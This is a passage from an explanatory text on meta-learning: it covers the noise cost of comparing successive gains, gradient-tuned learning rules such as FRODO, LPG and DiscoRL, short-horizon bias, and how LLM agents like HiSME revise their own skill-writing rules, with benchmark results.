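The simple formula for the step size covers only one step. If two steps use the same *a*, changing it alters where the first step ends, and therefore the slope that the second step follows. The calculation then needs second derivatives again. On the steep task with *a* = 0.1, two steps take *x* from 1 to 0.36, and a small increase in *a* moves that end point at a rate of −4.8. Ignoring the first step's effect on the second gives −6.4, which is a third too large in magnitude. *MetaOptimize* (2024) makes a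 similar criticism of one-step methods, which ignore how a step size affects errors further in the future. Some older methods do trace the step size's influence back through earlier steps, as *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (2019) explains.

Agents have the same problem. A two-case rule adopted in March changes the skills given to the executor in April, which changes the traces the procedure reads in May. A judgement about a single skill on a single trip omits these effects, but *J*₁ includes them because it compares the executor at the end of the run with the executor at the beginning.

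### What a second difference costs in noise

Every measured score is an average over a limited number of tasks, so it has a random error. Let *v* be the variance of one score, which is the average square of its error. If the errors in different scores are independent, their variances add when we add or subtract the scores. A score that counts double contributes 4*v*, because doubling an error quadruples its square.

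If two procedures start from the same agent, comparing them means subtracting one final score from the other, so the variance is 2*v*. If they start from different agents, the starting scores don't cancel, so the comparison involves four scores and the variance is 4*v*.

The third possibility is the one that comes most naturally to a system with a single history: did the latest round of changes bring more than the round before? Call the three scores in order *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. The difference between the two gains is

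(*s*₃ − *s*₂) − (*s*₂ − *s*₁) = *s*₃ − 2*s*₂ + *s*₁

and its variance is *v* + 4*v* + *v* = 6*v*. The middle score does the damage because it belongs to both gains. If luck makes it seven points too high, the first gain looks seven points too large and the second seven points too small, so the procedure seems to have got worse by 14 points.

If each score has the seven-point error of a 50-task test, the typical error is about 10 points when comparing two procedures from the same start, 14 when comparing procedures on different agents, and 17 when comparing successive gains. A *J*₂ of 4 points is too small for any of these comparisons to detect reliably. Testing both procedures on the same tasks reduces the error, because an unusually easy set then raises both scores.

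A theorem in *Estimating Computational Noise* (Moré and Wild, 2010) shows that taking differences *k* times multiplies the noise variance by (2*k*)!/(*k*!)², which is 2, 6 and 20 for the first three levels. Moré and Wild take repeated differences to reveal the noise, because the differences of a smooth curve shrink quickly when the points are close together and those of the noise do not. In one of their examples, a gently rising curve carries random errors of about 0.001. The differences between neighbouring values lie between 0.0075 and 0.0120, close to the true figure of about 0.01. The second differences range from −0.0034 to 0.0023, while the curve's own second difference is only about −0.0001, so anyone using them to judge the bend in the curve would be measuring noise.

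Comparing successive gains also introduces a bias that more data can't correct. Suppose the best possible agent solves 90 tasks in 100, and a procedure closes a quarter of the remaining gap in each round. Starting from 50, the agent reaches 60 and then 67.5. The gains are 10 and 7.5, so the procedure appears to have got worse although it never changed. Now suppose an outer loop improves the procedure after the first round, so that it closes 30% of the gap in the second. The agent reaches 69, but the gain of 9 is still smaller than the first, so the comparison would count a real improvement as a failure. Running the old and new procedures from the same agent at 60 would correctly show the improvement, with scores of 67.5 and 69. The average gain per proposed change, or meta-productivity, is a convenient working measure for an outer loop, but its trend over one run has the same bias.

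True second derivatives take even more samples to estimate when scores are the only evidence. To estimate a slope, one can test two points a distance *d* apart and divide the difference in their scores by *d*, which gives a variance of 2*v*/*d*². The usual estimate of a second derivative combines three scores with the same weights as before, 1, −2 and 1, and divides by *d*², which gives a variance of 6*v*/*d*⁴. If *d* is 0.1, the variances are 200*v* and 60,000*v*. A wider spacing reduces the noise but averages the curvature over a wider interval. *ES-MAML* (2019), which applies MAML to learning from rewards, calls accurate estimation of the Hessian a central problem.

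These sums also assume that the scores reflect real progress. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods with Online Scaling*, study step sizes that a system learns from small random samples of data. The simplest method takes a step based on one sample and then measures progress on that same sample. They construct a case in which this method never reaches the solution, even though every sample has the same best answer, because the step size it learns is ideal for each sample but poor for the data as a whole. Measuring progress on a second, independent sample removes the problem. The month-first skill would fail in the same way if the company judged it by repeating the American booking that produced it. The skill would get a perfect score but still get the French train ticket wrong.

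### Which parts of "second-order" are exact?

The subtraction is exact. *J*₁ and *J*₂ are defined for any procedure whose results can be scored, including one written as a page of English, and the noise calculations apply to them unchanged. The Hessian in MAML's derivative is also exact, but only for learners with numerical settings and smooth scores.

A meta-skill is second-order information only by analogy with calculus. A derivative requires changes that can be made arbitrarily small, and a rule such as "require two confirming cases" cannot be changed by a thousandth, so it has no first derivative and therefore no second. The orders in Li and colleagues' hierarchy count how many levels separate a change from the traces it eventually affects, which is no reason to expect the speed of Newton's method. A change two levels up need not involve second derivatives, as the step size shows. Computing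 *J*₂ from a common start takes only one subtraction between final scores, so anyone building an outer loop can use that comparison, which has a variance of 2*v*, without estimating curvature.

Even "first-order" describes written feedback only loosely. The idea that such feedback works like a gradient is popular among builders of prompt improvers, and Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They reasoned that if feedback behaves like a gradient, wrong training answers should lead to worse prompts. Wrong answers would have this effect in the bowl example. On the steep task, a learner wrongly told that the bottom is at *x* = 3 would move from 1 to 1.8 with a step size of 0.1, and its true error would rise from 2 to 6.48.

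Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers with wrong ones in three sets of problems: expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then used this feedback to improve its prompt. They found no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three. Their explanation is that the improved prompts mostly contained general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short, and rarely anything learned from a particular question. Asking the model to improve the prompt without any training questions raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic. Feedback was still often better than no data, so the attempts were useful even with false answers attached. The experiments had a good chance of detecting only large losses, so they could have missed modest ones.

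For skills and meta-skills, this means that an improvement in utility doesn't prove that the text contains information about utility. The text may include sound advice that the language model would have given before seeing any traces. Li and colleagues traced five of their learned meta-skills back to the candidate skills behind them and found rules more specific than generic prompting advice, including a warning against skills triggered by surface words such as "urgent". That is encouraging, but a language model can also write specific rules by reading the skills without using their results. A stronger test would follow Melcer and colleagues by shuffling the record, so that each skill appears with another skill's outcomes. If the outer loop then wrote meta-skills that worked just as well, the outcomes would have contributed nothing to them.

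## How is a learning rule tuned by gradients while it runs?

A rule such as "require two confirming cases" has no gradient, so an outer loop can only propose new wording and test it. If an improvement procedure's settings are numbers, the outer loop can calculate which way to move them. Much of the work on this approach comes from reinforcement learning, mostly with networks that play games and change their weights as they play. A booking agent with fixed weights can't use these methods directly, but its outer loop can fail in some of the same ways, and researchers have measured those failures in games.

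### Two updates that take turns

*Bilevel optimisation* is optimisation with a second optimisation problem inside it. The inner loop looks for parameters *x* that make a loss *f*, a measure of error, as small as possible. The outer loop looks for good settings *w* of the inner loop's rule, and judges them by the loss of the *x* that the rule produces. Taken literally, every new *w* would need a complete run of the inner loop from the start. A learner already at work has only one run, so it changes *x* and *w* in turn. Flennerhag and colleagues write the two updates as

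*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + φ(*x*ₜ₋₁, *w*ₜ)

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − ∇*h*ₜ(*w*ₜ) = *w*ₜ − *D*φ(*x*ₜ₋₁, *w*ₜ)ᵀ∇*f*(*x*ₜ)

The upper line is the inner loop. At step *t*, the update rule φ takes the current parameters and settings and returns the change to the parameters. The lower line is the outer loop, which moves the settings in the direction that lowers *h*ₜ(*w*). Here *h*ₜ(*w*) = *f*(*x*ₜ₋₁ + φ(*x*ₜ₋₁, *w*)) is the loss the learner would have after this step if its settings were *w*.

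The right-hand side shows how to calculate that direction. ∇*f*(*x*ₜ) lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter at the new point. *D*φ, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each parameter's change responds to each setting. The ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns so that the product has one entry per setting. Automatic differentiation software computes this product without writing out the table. In practice, a further constant scales the outer step.

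If the learning rule φ is plain gradient descent and *w* is its step size, the outer loop changes *w* in proportion to the dot product of two successive gradients, as in the method of Baydin and colleagues. φ can also be any other rule whose output varies smoothly with its settings. If it is a neural network with many thousands of settings, the outer loop adjusts a whole learning algorithm instead of a single step size.

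### Learning an objective within one lifetime

In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues used gradients to tune a learning rule while a single agent learned a single task, with no practice runs beforehand. Their system, FRODO, learns the objective that the agent is trained on.

An agent that plays a game usually estimates how much reward is still to come. To correct an estimate, it needs a target. A standard one is

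*G* = *R* + γ*v*(*S*′)

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *v*(*S*′) is its own estimate for the next situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Relying on one's own next estimate in this way is called bootstrapping. Researchers have designed many formulas for *G*. FRODO replaces the formula with a neural network that reads a stretch of play and outputs *G*.

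In each cycle, the agent updates its weights several times using targets from the target network, whose own weights stay fixed. The agent then plays a new stretch of the game, and FRODO evaluates it on that play with a conventional loss designed by people. FRODO differentiates this loss back through all the agent's updates and adjusts the target network in the direction that would have reduced it. The next cycle continues with the same agent. Like the independent sample in Zhang and colleagues' work on step sizes, the new stretch of play keeps FRODO from evaluating an update on the data that produced it.

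Xu and colleagues designed FRODO to learn a target rather than the loss itself because the agent's estimates can settle at a target, whereas a learned loss can push them away without limit. A rule that learns over many practice lifetimes can correct a failure from one lifetime in the next, but FRODO has only one. On eight Atari games, a version that learned the loss performed poorly throughout.

FRODO also needed some guidance from its designers to learn its objective. They penalised the network when a target strayed far from the next reward plus the discounted next target, because most hand-written targets stay close to that sum. Performance on the eight games dropped significantly without the penalty, and it also fell when the penalty was ten times as strong.

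In the first of two small tests of FRODO, the agent had to catch a falling pellet and learned from stretches of only three moves, too short to show how most drops end. FRODO still reached perfect play, which is impossible by looking only three moves ahead, so it must have learned some form of bootstrapping. In the second test, the reward at one end of a corridor kept switching between 0 and −1. FRODO's predictions were more accurate than a standard method's at every setting tried, and they recovered faster after each switch.

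The large test ran FRODO separately on each of 57 Atari games for 16 billion frames. FRODO learned more slowly than IMPALA, a strong agent with a fixed hand-written objective, but eventually overtook it on the median score. At 60 frames a second, 16 billion frames is more than eight years of play, and 80 times the 200 million frames common in Atari tests. An outer loop that needs this much data before it helps is of little use to a company with a few thousand bookings a year. Xu and colleagues suggest that FRODO won because its objective could change as the agent improved. The learned target did vary during training, and in every game examined except Pong it moved well away from the hand-written one. But the comparison with IMPALA doesn't show whether FRODO won because its target kept changing or because it found a better target.

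### Rules learned beforehand

A learning rule can be tuned over many agents' lifetimes, so that no single agent has to do the whole search. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues trained a rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) on agents in many environments at once. When an agent's lifetime ended, a new agent replaced it, and training of the same rule continued. After training, they stopped updating the rule and gave it to new agents.

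LPG is a neural network that processes a stretch of an agent's experience backwards. At each step, its inputs are the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount, the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and 30 numbers that the agent outputs for each situation, which have no preassigned meaning. The inputs don't include the screen or the list of possible actions, so the same rule can be used in a grid world and an Atari game. LPG computes how the agent should change its behaviour and what the 30 numbers should have been, and the outer loop adjusts LPG so that its outputs lead to better play.

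The numbers came to encode future reward. Oh and colleagues could recover the agent's true expected reward from them at several discount rates, so LPG had learned something like *v* without being given it. A version that used a conventional *v* instead of learning what to predict did much worse.

LPG was trained only on fifteen toy environments, which were variations on small grids with objects to collect and on chains of choices where the first choice decides a much later reward. It beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of them. It then reached superhuman scores on 14 Atari games, which were far more complex than its training environments, but it was still behind A2C on Atari overall. The training environments needed different step sizes, which gave the outer loop contradictory gradients. Oh and colleagues therefore added a separate mechanism that chose a step size for each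 lifetime, though a person had to choose the step size on new environments.

The 2025 successor, DiscoRL, kept the idea but replaced the toy environments with hard games. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe two versions in *disco rl*, the website for their *Nature* article. They trained Disco57 on 57 Atari games and tested it on ProcGen, whose games generate new levels each time, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They trained Disco103 on all three sets. They also used both versions to train agents on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), although neither rule had been trained on these games.

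According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, better than earlier hand-designed rules. This score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where 1 is human level. The outer loop trained the rule on these same games, so tests on other environments are better evidence of its generality. In those tests, DiscoRL beat the best existing methods on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. Like LPG, the rule improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

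Finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of experience to reach its best rule. DiscoRL learns its rule beforehand, so many agents can share the result of this computation, but the rule no longer changes while they learn at run time.

Kirsch (2025) points out in *Automating AI Research* that even methods like LPG rely on many fixed components designed by people. One is backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to an error. LPG sets targets for the agent's outputs, and backpropagation turns those targets into changes to the weights.

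### What learned rules did in 2026

Gaspard tested whether a learning rule could be trained on games that nobody designed. The games were neural networks whose random weights determined what each action did and how much reward it earned. Gaspard kept sixteen in which a learning agent could beat simple habits, such as always repeating one action, and trained a rule on them by the DiscoRL method. Training took about 616 hours of graphics-processor time. On all 26 games tested, six of them made by people, agents learned better with the resulting rule, GREMLIN, than with the same network before training. Because only the training differs, this is good evidence that the rule improved, although it comes from a single training run.

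The six human-designed games also provide a check on Disco103. The table gives each method's scores after 4 million decisions, averaged over five agents. Higher scores are better. DQN is a hand-designed algorithm from 2015.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
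| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six, including two Atari games, the kind of game it was trained on. It was tested under unusual conditions, with small networks, short training, and the console's memory as input instead of the images its original agents received. The result doesn't contradict the *Nature* scores, but it suggests that a learned rule's advantage depends on using it roughly as its discoverers did. GREMLIN was also erratic. On Space Invaders, three of its agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule.

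A working agent may also share its environment with other agents that are learning. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, gave the released Disco103 rule to agents that had to cooperate. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07, but when they paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training, so only the partner had improved. After training eight times as long, the Disco103 agents overtook those using MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method, both with their own partners and with unfamiliar ones. In a cooperative cooking game, Disco103 agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, against 2.99 for MAPPO. A rule learned in single-agent games can therefore work in multi-agent ones, but a rising team score is weak evidence that the rule is working.

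*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) replaces gradients in the outer loop with language models that write and revise candidate learning rules as programs. Each program supplies a loss, and the inner loop still follows the gradient of that loss.

### Why looking a few steps ahead misleads

The two equations above evaluate a setting by the loss after one update. FRODO and LPG evaluate it over several updates, which is still only a small part of a lifetime. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that such short horizons favour settings that help immediately. Even when the outer loop covered 100 steps, it selected step sizes several orders of magnitude too small for training that lasts thousands of steps.

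They explain the bias with a bowl-shaped loss and noisy measurements. A version with two numbers is enough to see it. Let the loss be

½*x*² + ½(0.01)*y*²

Optimisation starts at *x* = 0, the bottom of the steep direction, and *y* = 10, far from the bottom of the shallow one. Each measurement of the slope in the steep direction has a random error with a typical size of 1. The starting loss is 0.5, all of it from *y*. A larger step size *a* moves *y* towards the bottom faster, since each step multiplies *y* by 1 − 0.01*a*, but it also makes the random errors move *x* more.

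| Step size | Average loss after 1 step | Average loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49995 | 0.412 |
| 0.1 | 0.504 | 0.094 |

An outer loop that optimises one step ahead would set the value to 0.01, which is almost exactly the best for a single step, but the best fixed value over 1,000 steps is about 0.17. Reselecting the value before every step hardly helps, because it never rises above 0.02. The harm from noise appears immediately, while progress in *y* takes hundreds of steps to appear.

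For the same reason, an outer loop that judged the two-case rule for booking skills by the next few trips would reject it.

The obvious remedy is to look further ahead, but this takes a lot of memory. To send a gradient back through a series of updates, the computer normally has to store the learner's state at each one. For a network with 10 million weights of four bytes each, the weights alone take 40 megabytes per update, so 100 updates take 4 gigabytes and 10,000 take 400 gigabytes. Oh and colleagues cut off LPG's gradients after a limited number of updates because they lacked memory. The DiscoRL team saved memory by recomputing some intermediate results when needed and moving some parameters elsewhere in the meantime. Another option is to carry the derivatives forward as the learner runs. This needs no stored history, but it takes as much memory as an extra copy of the parameters for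 every setting being tuned. It is therefore practical for tuning a single step size, but not for tuning all the weights of a neural network.

Gradients computed through many steps are also unstable. On the steep task from the previous chapter, where a step of size *a* multiplies *x* by 1 − 4*a*, a step of size 1 multiplies any small change in the starting value of *x* by −3. After 20 steps, the change is about 3.5 billion times larger. With a step size of 0.1, the factor is 0.6, and less than a twenty-thousandth of the change remains after 20 steps. An outer loop that differentiates through 20 steps may therefore get an enormous gradient or almost none, depending on the settings it is adjusting.

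Evolution strategies avoid both problems because they don't differentiate through training. The outer loop makes many slightly altered copies of the rule, trains an agent fully with each, and moves the rule towards the alterations that produced the best agents. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) used this method to improve PPO, a widely used algorithm. The new rule was trained on one simulated robot and beat PPO on others, but it started close to PPO, and a version that started from scratch did much worse. The method also needs a full training run for every altered copy, which was practical for Lu and colleagues because their simulator trained hundreds of agents a minute. A system with only one lifetime can't use it. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had made very few direct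 comparisons to find out which method is best when both are possible.

### Aiming at one's own future

Bootstrapped meta-learning takes later learning into account without backpropagating through more updates. In AIhub's *Bootstrapped meta-learning* (2022), Sebastian Flennerhag, one of the method's inventors, compares it to seeing what a pupil would know after two more years of school and asking how to change the curriculum so that the pupil learns it in one.

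The learner makes a few updates with its current rule, and the outer loop records the result. The learner then makes more updates with the same rule, followed by a final *grounded* step that uses an algorithm known to improve the learner, such as plain gradient descent. The end point becomes a target, and the outer loop adjusts the rule so that the first few updates would have ended closer to it. The outer loop treats the target as fixed, so the gradient passes only through those first updates. The extra updates take time but do not increase the memory needed to compute the gradient.

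On the steep task, a rule with step size 0.1 moves *x* from 1 to 0.6 in one step and to 0.36 in a second. A grounded step, also of size 0.1, then moves it to 0.216. The rule would need a step size of 0.196 to reach 0.216 in a single step, so the outer loop raises the step size from 0.1 towards 0.196, which is much closer to the ideal 0.25.

The grounded step matters when the rule is bad. If the step size is −0.1, the learner moves uphill, from 1 to 1.4 and then to 1.96. With 1.96 as the target, the outer loop would make the rule climb faster. A grounded step of size 0.1 brings the target back to 1.176, which is below 1.4, so the outer loop makes the rule less harmful. A grounded step of 0.05 would only bring it back to 1.568, which is still above 1.4, so the rule would get worse. Flennerhag calls the step a simple heuristic, and at the time of the interview the team was still working out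 when improvement could be guaranteed.

In the Atari test, the team took the best existing agent of its kind, which already tuned its own settings as it played, and changed only its outer loop's target. The median score over the 57 games rose from about 350% of human level to 610%. This comparison is cleaner than FRODO's against IMPALA because both agents had an outer loop and differed only in its target. Flennerhag attributes about 40% of the gain to looking further ahead and the rest to a smoother problem for the outer loop, since the team could measure closeness to the target by the agent's behaviour instead of its raw weights.

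The 2023 theory by Flennerhag and colleagues helps explain why a target in the future is useful. They prove that, for a bowl-shaped loss, ordinary online tuning guarantees an error bound proportional to 1/*T* after *T* steps. Learning a good rule improves the constant in this bound but not the rate. If the outer loop also has a good guess of its next gradient, the bound improves to 1/*T*², so ten times as many steps cut it to a hundredth instead of a tenth. A bootstrapped target can supply such a guess. The proof requires the update to depend linearly on its settings, which holds for step sizes but not for most neural networks. In an image-recognition test that did not meet these conditions, adding the guess still sped up training, while standard online tuning did not give the same speedup.

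### Tuning the tuner

Every outer loop described so far has its own settings, such as step size. *Gradient Descent* (2019) tunes those settings with another gradient step, tunes that step's settings with a further one, and so on. Automatic differentiation computes the derivatives at every level, so nobody has to work them out by hand. Chandra and colleagues found that the result depended less on the top level's settings as they added more levels.

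On the steep task, three steps with a fixed step size of 0.01 take *x* from 1 only to 0.885. If an outer loop adds 0.01 times the product of the two latest slopes to the step size after each new slope, the step size rises to 0.16 and then 0.21, and *x* reaches 0.047 after three steps. With a multiplier of 0.1, however, the step size jumps to 1.55 and sends *x* to almost −5. The outer loop makes the choice of step size less important, but a poor choice of multiplier can still ruin the result, which is the reason for adding another level above it.

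The computation and memory a level needs depend on how many settings it has. If each level has a single setting, the derivative for the next level up is a product of quantities that the lower levels have already calculated, so it takes about one more multiplication. If every weight has its own step size, each such level adds as many numbers as the network has weights, and many levels together soon take more memory than the network itself.

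Adding levels does not make the outer loop account for more future updates. If the settings at every level are tuned to reduce the loss after the next update, the whole stack has the bias towards small steps that Wu and colleagues found. A person also still has to choose the number at the top level, unless the rule can modify itself and so needs no level above it.

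## How can a working agent revise its own rules for learning?

An outer loop that edits written rules has no gradient to follow. Li and colleagues' system, HiSME, instead uses its record of how each skill performed after the improvement procedure wrote it. HiSME uses a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the executor and for every other task that needs a language model.

### Writing skills from one trace or from several

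The library of skills starts empty. At each turn of a task, a search program picks a few skills and adds their full text to the executor's prompt. It compares each skill with the user's request, the conversation so far and any recent tool errors. Skills rank higher if they share words or meaning with that material, concern the right tools and have a good history.

After each task, the *extractor* searches the trace for anything worth reusing. A lesson from one trace is uncertain, so Li and colleagues have the extractor draft three candidates each time.

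The *refactorer* writes skills from groups of similar traces. To find these groups, HiSME cuts traces into segments and scores the similarity of pairs of segments. Shared word sequences make up 45% of the score, closeness in meaning 35% and shared error messages 20%. HiSME links pairs that score at least 0.18 and searches for cliques, which are sets of segments all linked to one another. A clique normally has to cover at least two tasks, and its segments must share something nameable, such as a tool or a failed precondition. The refactorer then writes a skill for what they share.

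In the booking example, an extractor given only the American form could easily write "enter the month before the day". A refactorer given American and French bookings together would be more likely to write "check which order the form expects".

### Testing and repairing a skill

A language model writes a *bundle* of small tests for each skill to check that it works as intended. HiSME also stores the labels (helpful, harmful or neutral) that the model gives the skill after later tasks, and counts how often the search program retrieves the skill and how often the executor uses it.

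If this evidence points to a fault, the *refiner* rewrites the skill. The new version goes into use only if it passes the bundle, which therefore acts as a gate. A *filter* removes bad skills without rewriting them. Let *h* be the number of harmful labels that a skill received in the latest period and *p* the number of helpful ones. The filter disables the skill if

*h* ≥ τ and *p* < τₚ

where τ and τₚ are thresholds that people set beforehand. If τ is 2 and τₚ is 1, two harmful labels are enough to disable a skill with no helpful ones. A skill with ten harmful labels and one helpful label stays in use, so the refiner has to limit the damage.

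One of the simulated tools in Li and colleagues' tests controls a car whose engine starts only with the brake pedal down. The extractor wrote a skill instructing the executor to press the brake before starting the engine, and the skill was labelled helpful on later traces. A maintenance test then showed that the executor could follow the skill and still fail, because it might press the pedal only halfway, to 0.5 on the tool's scale. The refiner added that the pedal position must be exactly 1.0, and that the skill does not apply if the brake is already fully down.

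A skill for a share-trading tool contained instructions for using the order number from the previous turn to look up an order when the user asked to confirm it. This worked until a user asked about an old order in a session where the executor had placed none, and the skill led the executor towards the wrong steps. The refiner then narrowed the skill's trigger to the turn immediately after an order.

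Skills often apply too broadly. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) compared six existing ways of writing skills on six benchmarks. Of the 21 finished skills that raised scores on the training tasks, only five kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, and three kept none of it. The skills that transferred poorly often turned the fix for one task into a rule for every task. For example, one skill advised creating a summary file when a task requires one, and an edit changed this to always creating one. After this edit, success on the training tasks rose by five points, but success on new tasks fell by five.

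### Rewriting the rules

The refiner can only narrow such skills one at a time, so HiSME's outer loop tries to change the process that produces them. Its record has separate buffers for the extractor, the refactorer and the refiner, and includes each skill's test results and labels, and whether the filter disabled it. Every five tasks, the language model reads a sample from each buffer and that component's current meta-skills, then writes a new list of at most five rules to include in the component's prompt. Once the list is full, the model can add a rule only by dropping or merging others.

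The extractor's rule about words such as "urgent" arose from tasks involving a travel service with customer support. The extractor had written skills that prescribed a procedure whenever a customer's message contained a word like "urgent" or "problem", and these skills led the executor to act in ways that hurt the result or had no basis in the task. The new rule prohibited procedures that depend on emotional words or on the form of a question. It required triggers that the agent could verify, such as the state of the system, a precondition of a tool, or a value passed from one turn to a later one. The rule also covered words that had not come up yet, such as "emergency".

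Another of the extractor's rules came from two skills with opposite results. One, about invoices, helped by telling the executor to leave out an insurance number the request didn't need. The other told it to keep support messages short, and probably stopped it from contacting support when the task required it. Under the resulting rule, the extractor accepts advice about a tool's inputs only if several independent traces confirm it, and rejects style preferences unless they reflect a requirement of the tool or prevent errors.

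The outer loop also added a rule to deal with the near-duplicates of the brake skill. The extractor must now merge candidates that describe the same sequence of preconditions and keep the clearer version.

### A gate for skills but none for rules

In HiSME, a rewritten skill has to pass its tests before the executor sees it, but a rewritten rule takes effect as soon as the program can parse the model's answer. HiSME never runs the old and new rules side by side, so evidence against a bad rule has to build up from the skills it spoils.

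Even the gate for skills is weaker than it sounds, because the refiner can change the tests along with the skill, so the same model can write both a skill and the tests it must pass. Sometimes the refiner should change the tests, since a skill with a narrower scope needs different ones.

Li and colleagues warn that wrong labels can make the system disable useful skills or keep harmful ones. The labels also enter the buffers, so errors in them can lead to wrong rules. Piao and colleagues tested a related judgement by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, estimate how likely each of 45 edits proposed by existing methods was to fix a task or break one. On spreadsheet tasks, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.39 with the actual change on new tasks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On biomedical programming tasks, the correlation was about zero. The model did much better with finished skills.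 In 108 of 126 pairs, the skill it rated higher also scored higher in the test.

GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the text of each edit, while the model that assigns labels in HiSME is also given a trace and its score. HiSME's labels are therefore probably more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts.

An agent can test a rule change directly. *Learning from Revision Consequences* describes HMED, a system that restores the skill library, history and task to their state when the problem behind a proposed change first came up. It then searches for skills once under the old rules and once under the new ones. It repeats the comparison from one other saved state, and adopts the new rules only if they do better on average. It also records what each change did, including the changes it rejects, and shows these records to the model that proposes later ones.

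HMED's comparisons often contradicted simpler evidence, which was whether the search after a rule change had gone well. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the two conflicted for 15 of the 33 changes where both were clear. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, they conflicted for 18 of 24. HiSME's buffers have a similar weakness, since skills written after a rule change are also used on different tasks and with a different library.

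However, the disagreement doesn't prove that HMED's comparison is the correct one, because each comparison consists of a few short runs. In one documented case, HMED adopted new rules after they raised the score from 0.80 to 0.84 at one saved state and made no difference at the other. The method also needs states it can restore, so a travel company could use it only with simulated bookings.

Piao and colleagues' system, GSO, avoids bad stored skills by not storing any. It keeps only a six-part guide to writing skills. For each task, a model reads the guide and the task's files and tools, writes a new skill, and discards it afterwards. A booking agent of this kind could look at the American form, write "this form puts the month first", and discard that line before it reached the French site.

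GSO also tests each edit to the guide itself. An edit changes one part of the guide, and GSO keeps it only if it fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks. GSO had the highest score on all six benchmarks, between 4.3 and 22.5 points above the best existing method. Part of that lead may come from GSO's checks on its own output and its option to retry a task once, which the other methods lack. The guide stays fixed once testing begins, so GSO learns its rules only beforehand.

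### Results on tool use and in Minecraft

Li and colleagues tested HiSME on part of BFCL-v4, a benchmark in which a model must call software tools correctly over several turns of a conversation. According to the 2025 paper *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, leading models handled single calls very well but still struggled with memory and long chains of decisions. In one task, a user asks to see a list of shares, remove the first one, buy 100 Apple shares at the market price, check the order and then cancel it. The executor must take the name of the first share from the list, look up the price before buying, and use the new order's number in the last two steps. The main measure is the proportion of tasks that pass the benchmark's official check.

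The other benchmark was MineDojo, in which the executor collects materials and makes objects in Minecraft. The executor writes short Python programs that combine basic actions such as moving, turning and attacking, and receives a text description of the blocks and creatures in view.

HiSME learned from 150 tasks on BFCL and 30 on MineDojo. Li and colleagues then froze the skill library and tested it on 50 other BFCL tasks and 30 other MineDojo tasks. They ran each method three times. The test scores measure the final library's quality, not how many tasks the agent failed while learning. HiSME revised its rules every five tasks, which meant 30 revisions on BFCL but only six on MineDojo. The last revision in each run came too late to affect the library.

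The most informative comparison is between HiSME and a version whose rules stay fixed, because the two share the same inner loop. Li and colleagues also tested three systems with other fixed procedures. SkillX builds a library with several levels, from plans down to single actions. AWM stores workflows from successful traces, and Memento stores lessons from reflection on past attempts. The table gives average success rates and the total tokens used for learning and testing.

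| Method | Success on BFCL-v4 | Success on MineDojo | Tokens on BFCL-v4 (millions) | Tokens on MineDojo (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0.580 | 0.689 | 3.4 | 27.4 |
| AWM | 0.647 | 0.567 | 13.9 | 34.1 |
| Memento | 0.607 | 0.833 | 15.0 | 29.0 |
| SkillX | 0.747 | 0.733 | 14.4 | 33.8 |
| HiSME with fixed rules | 0.760 | 0.700 | 15.0 | 39.7 |
| HiSME | 0.800 | 0.856 | 15.4 | 27.8 |

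On BFCL, the inner loop brought most of the improvement. The outer loop added four points, which is two more tasks in a test of 50 and less than the 5.3-point spread between HiSME's three runs. On a measure that gives partial credit, the outer loop raised the average only from 0.820 to 0.827.

On MineDojo, the inner loop alone barely helped. Over the three runs, the executor succeeded in 62 of 90 attempts without skills, 63 with skills from the fixed rules and 77 with the full system. Strikingly few revisions produced this improvement. It's unclear which rules were responsible, because Li and colleagues ran their further analyses only on BFCL to limit costs.

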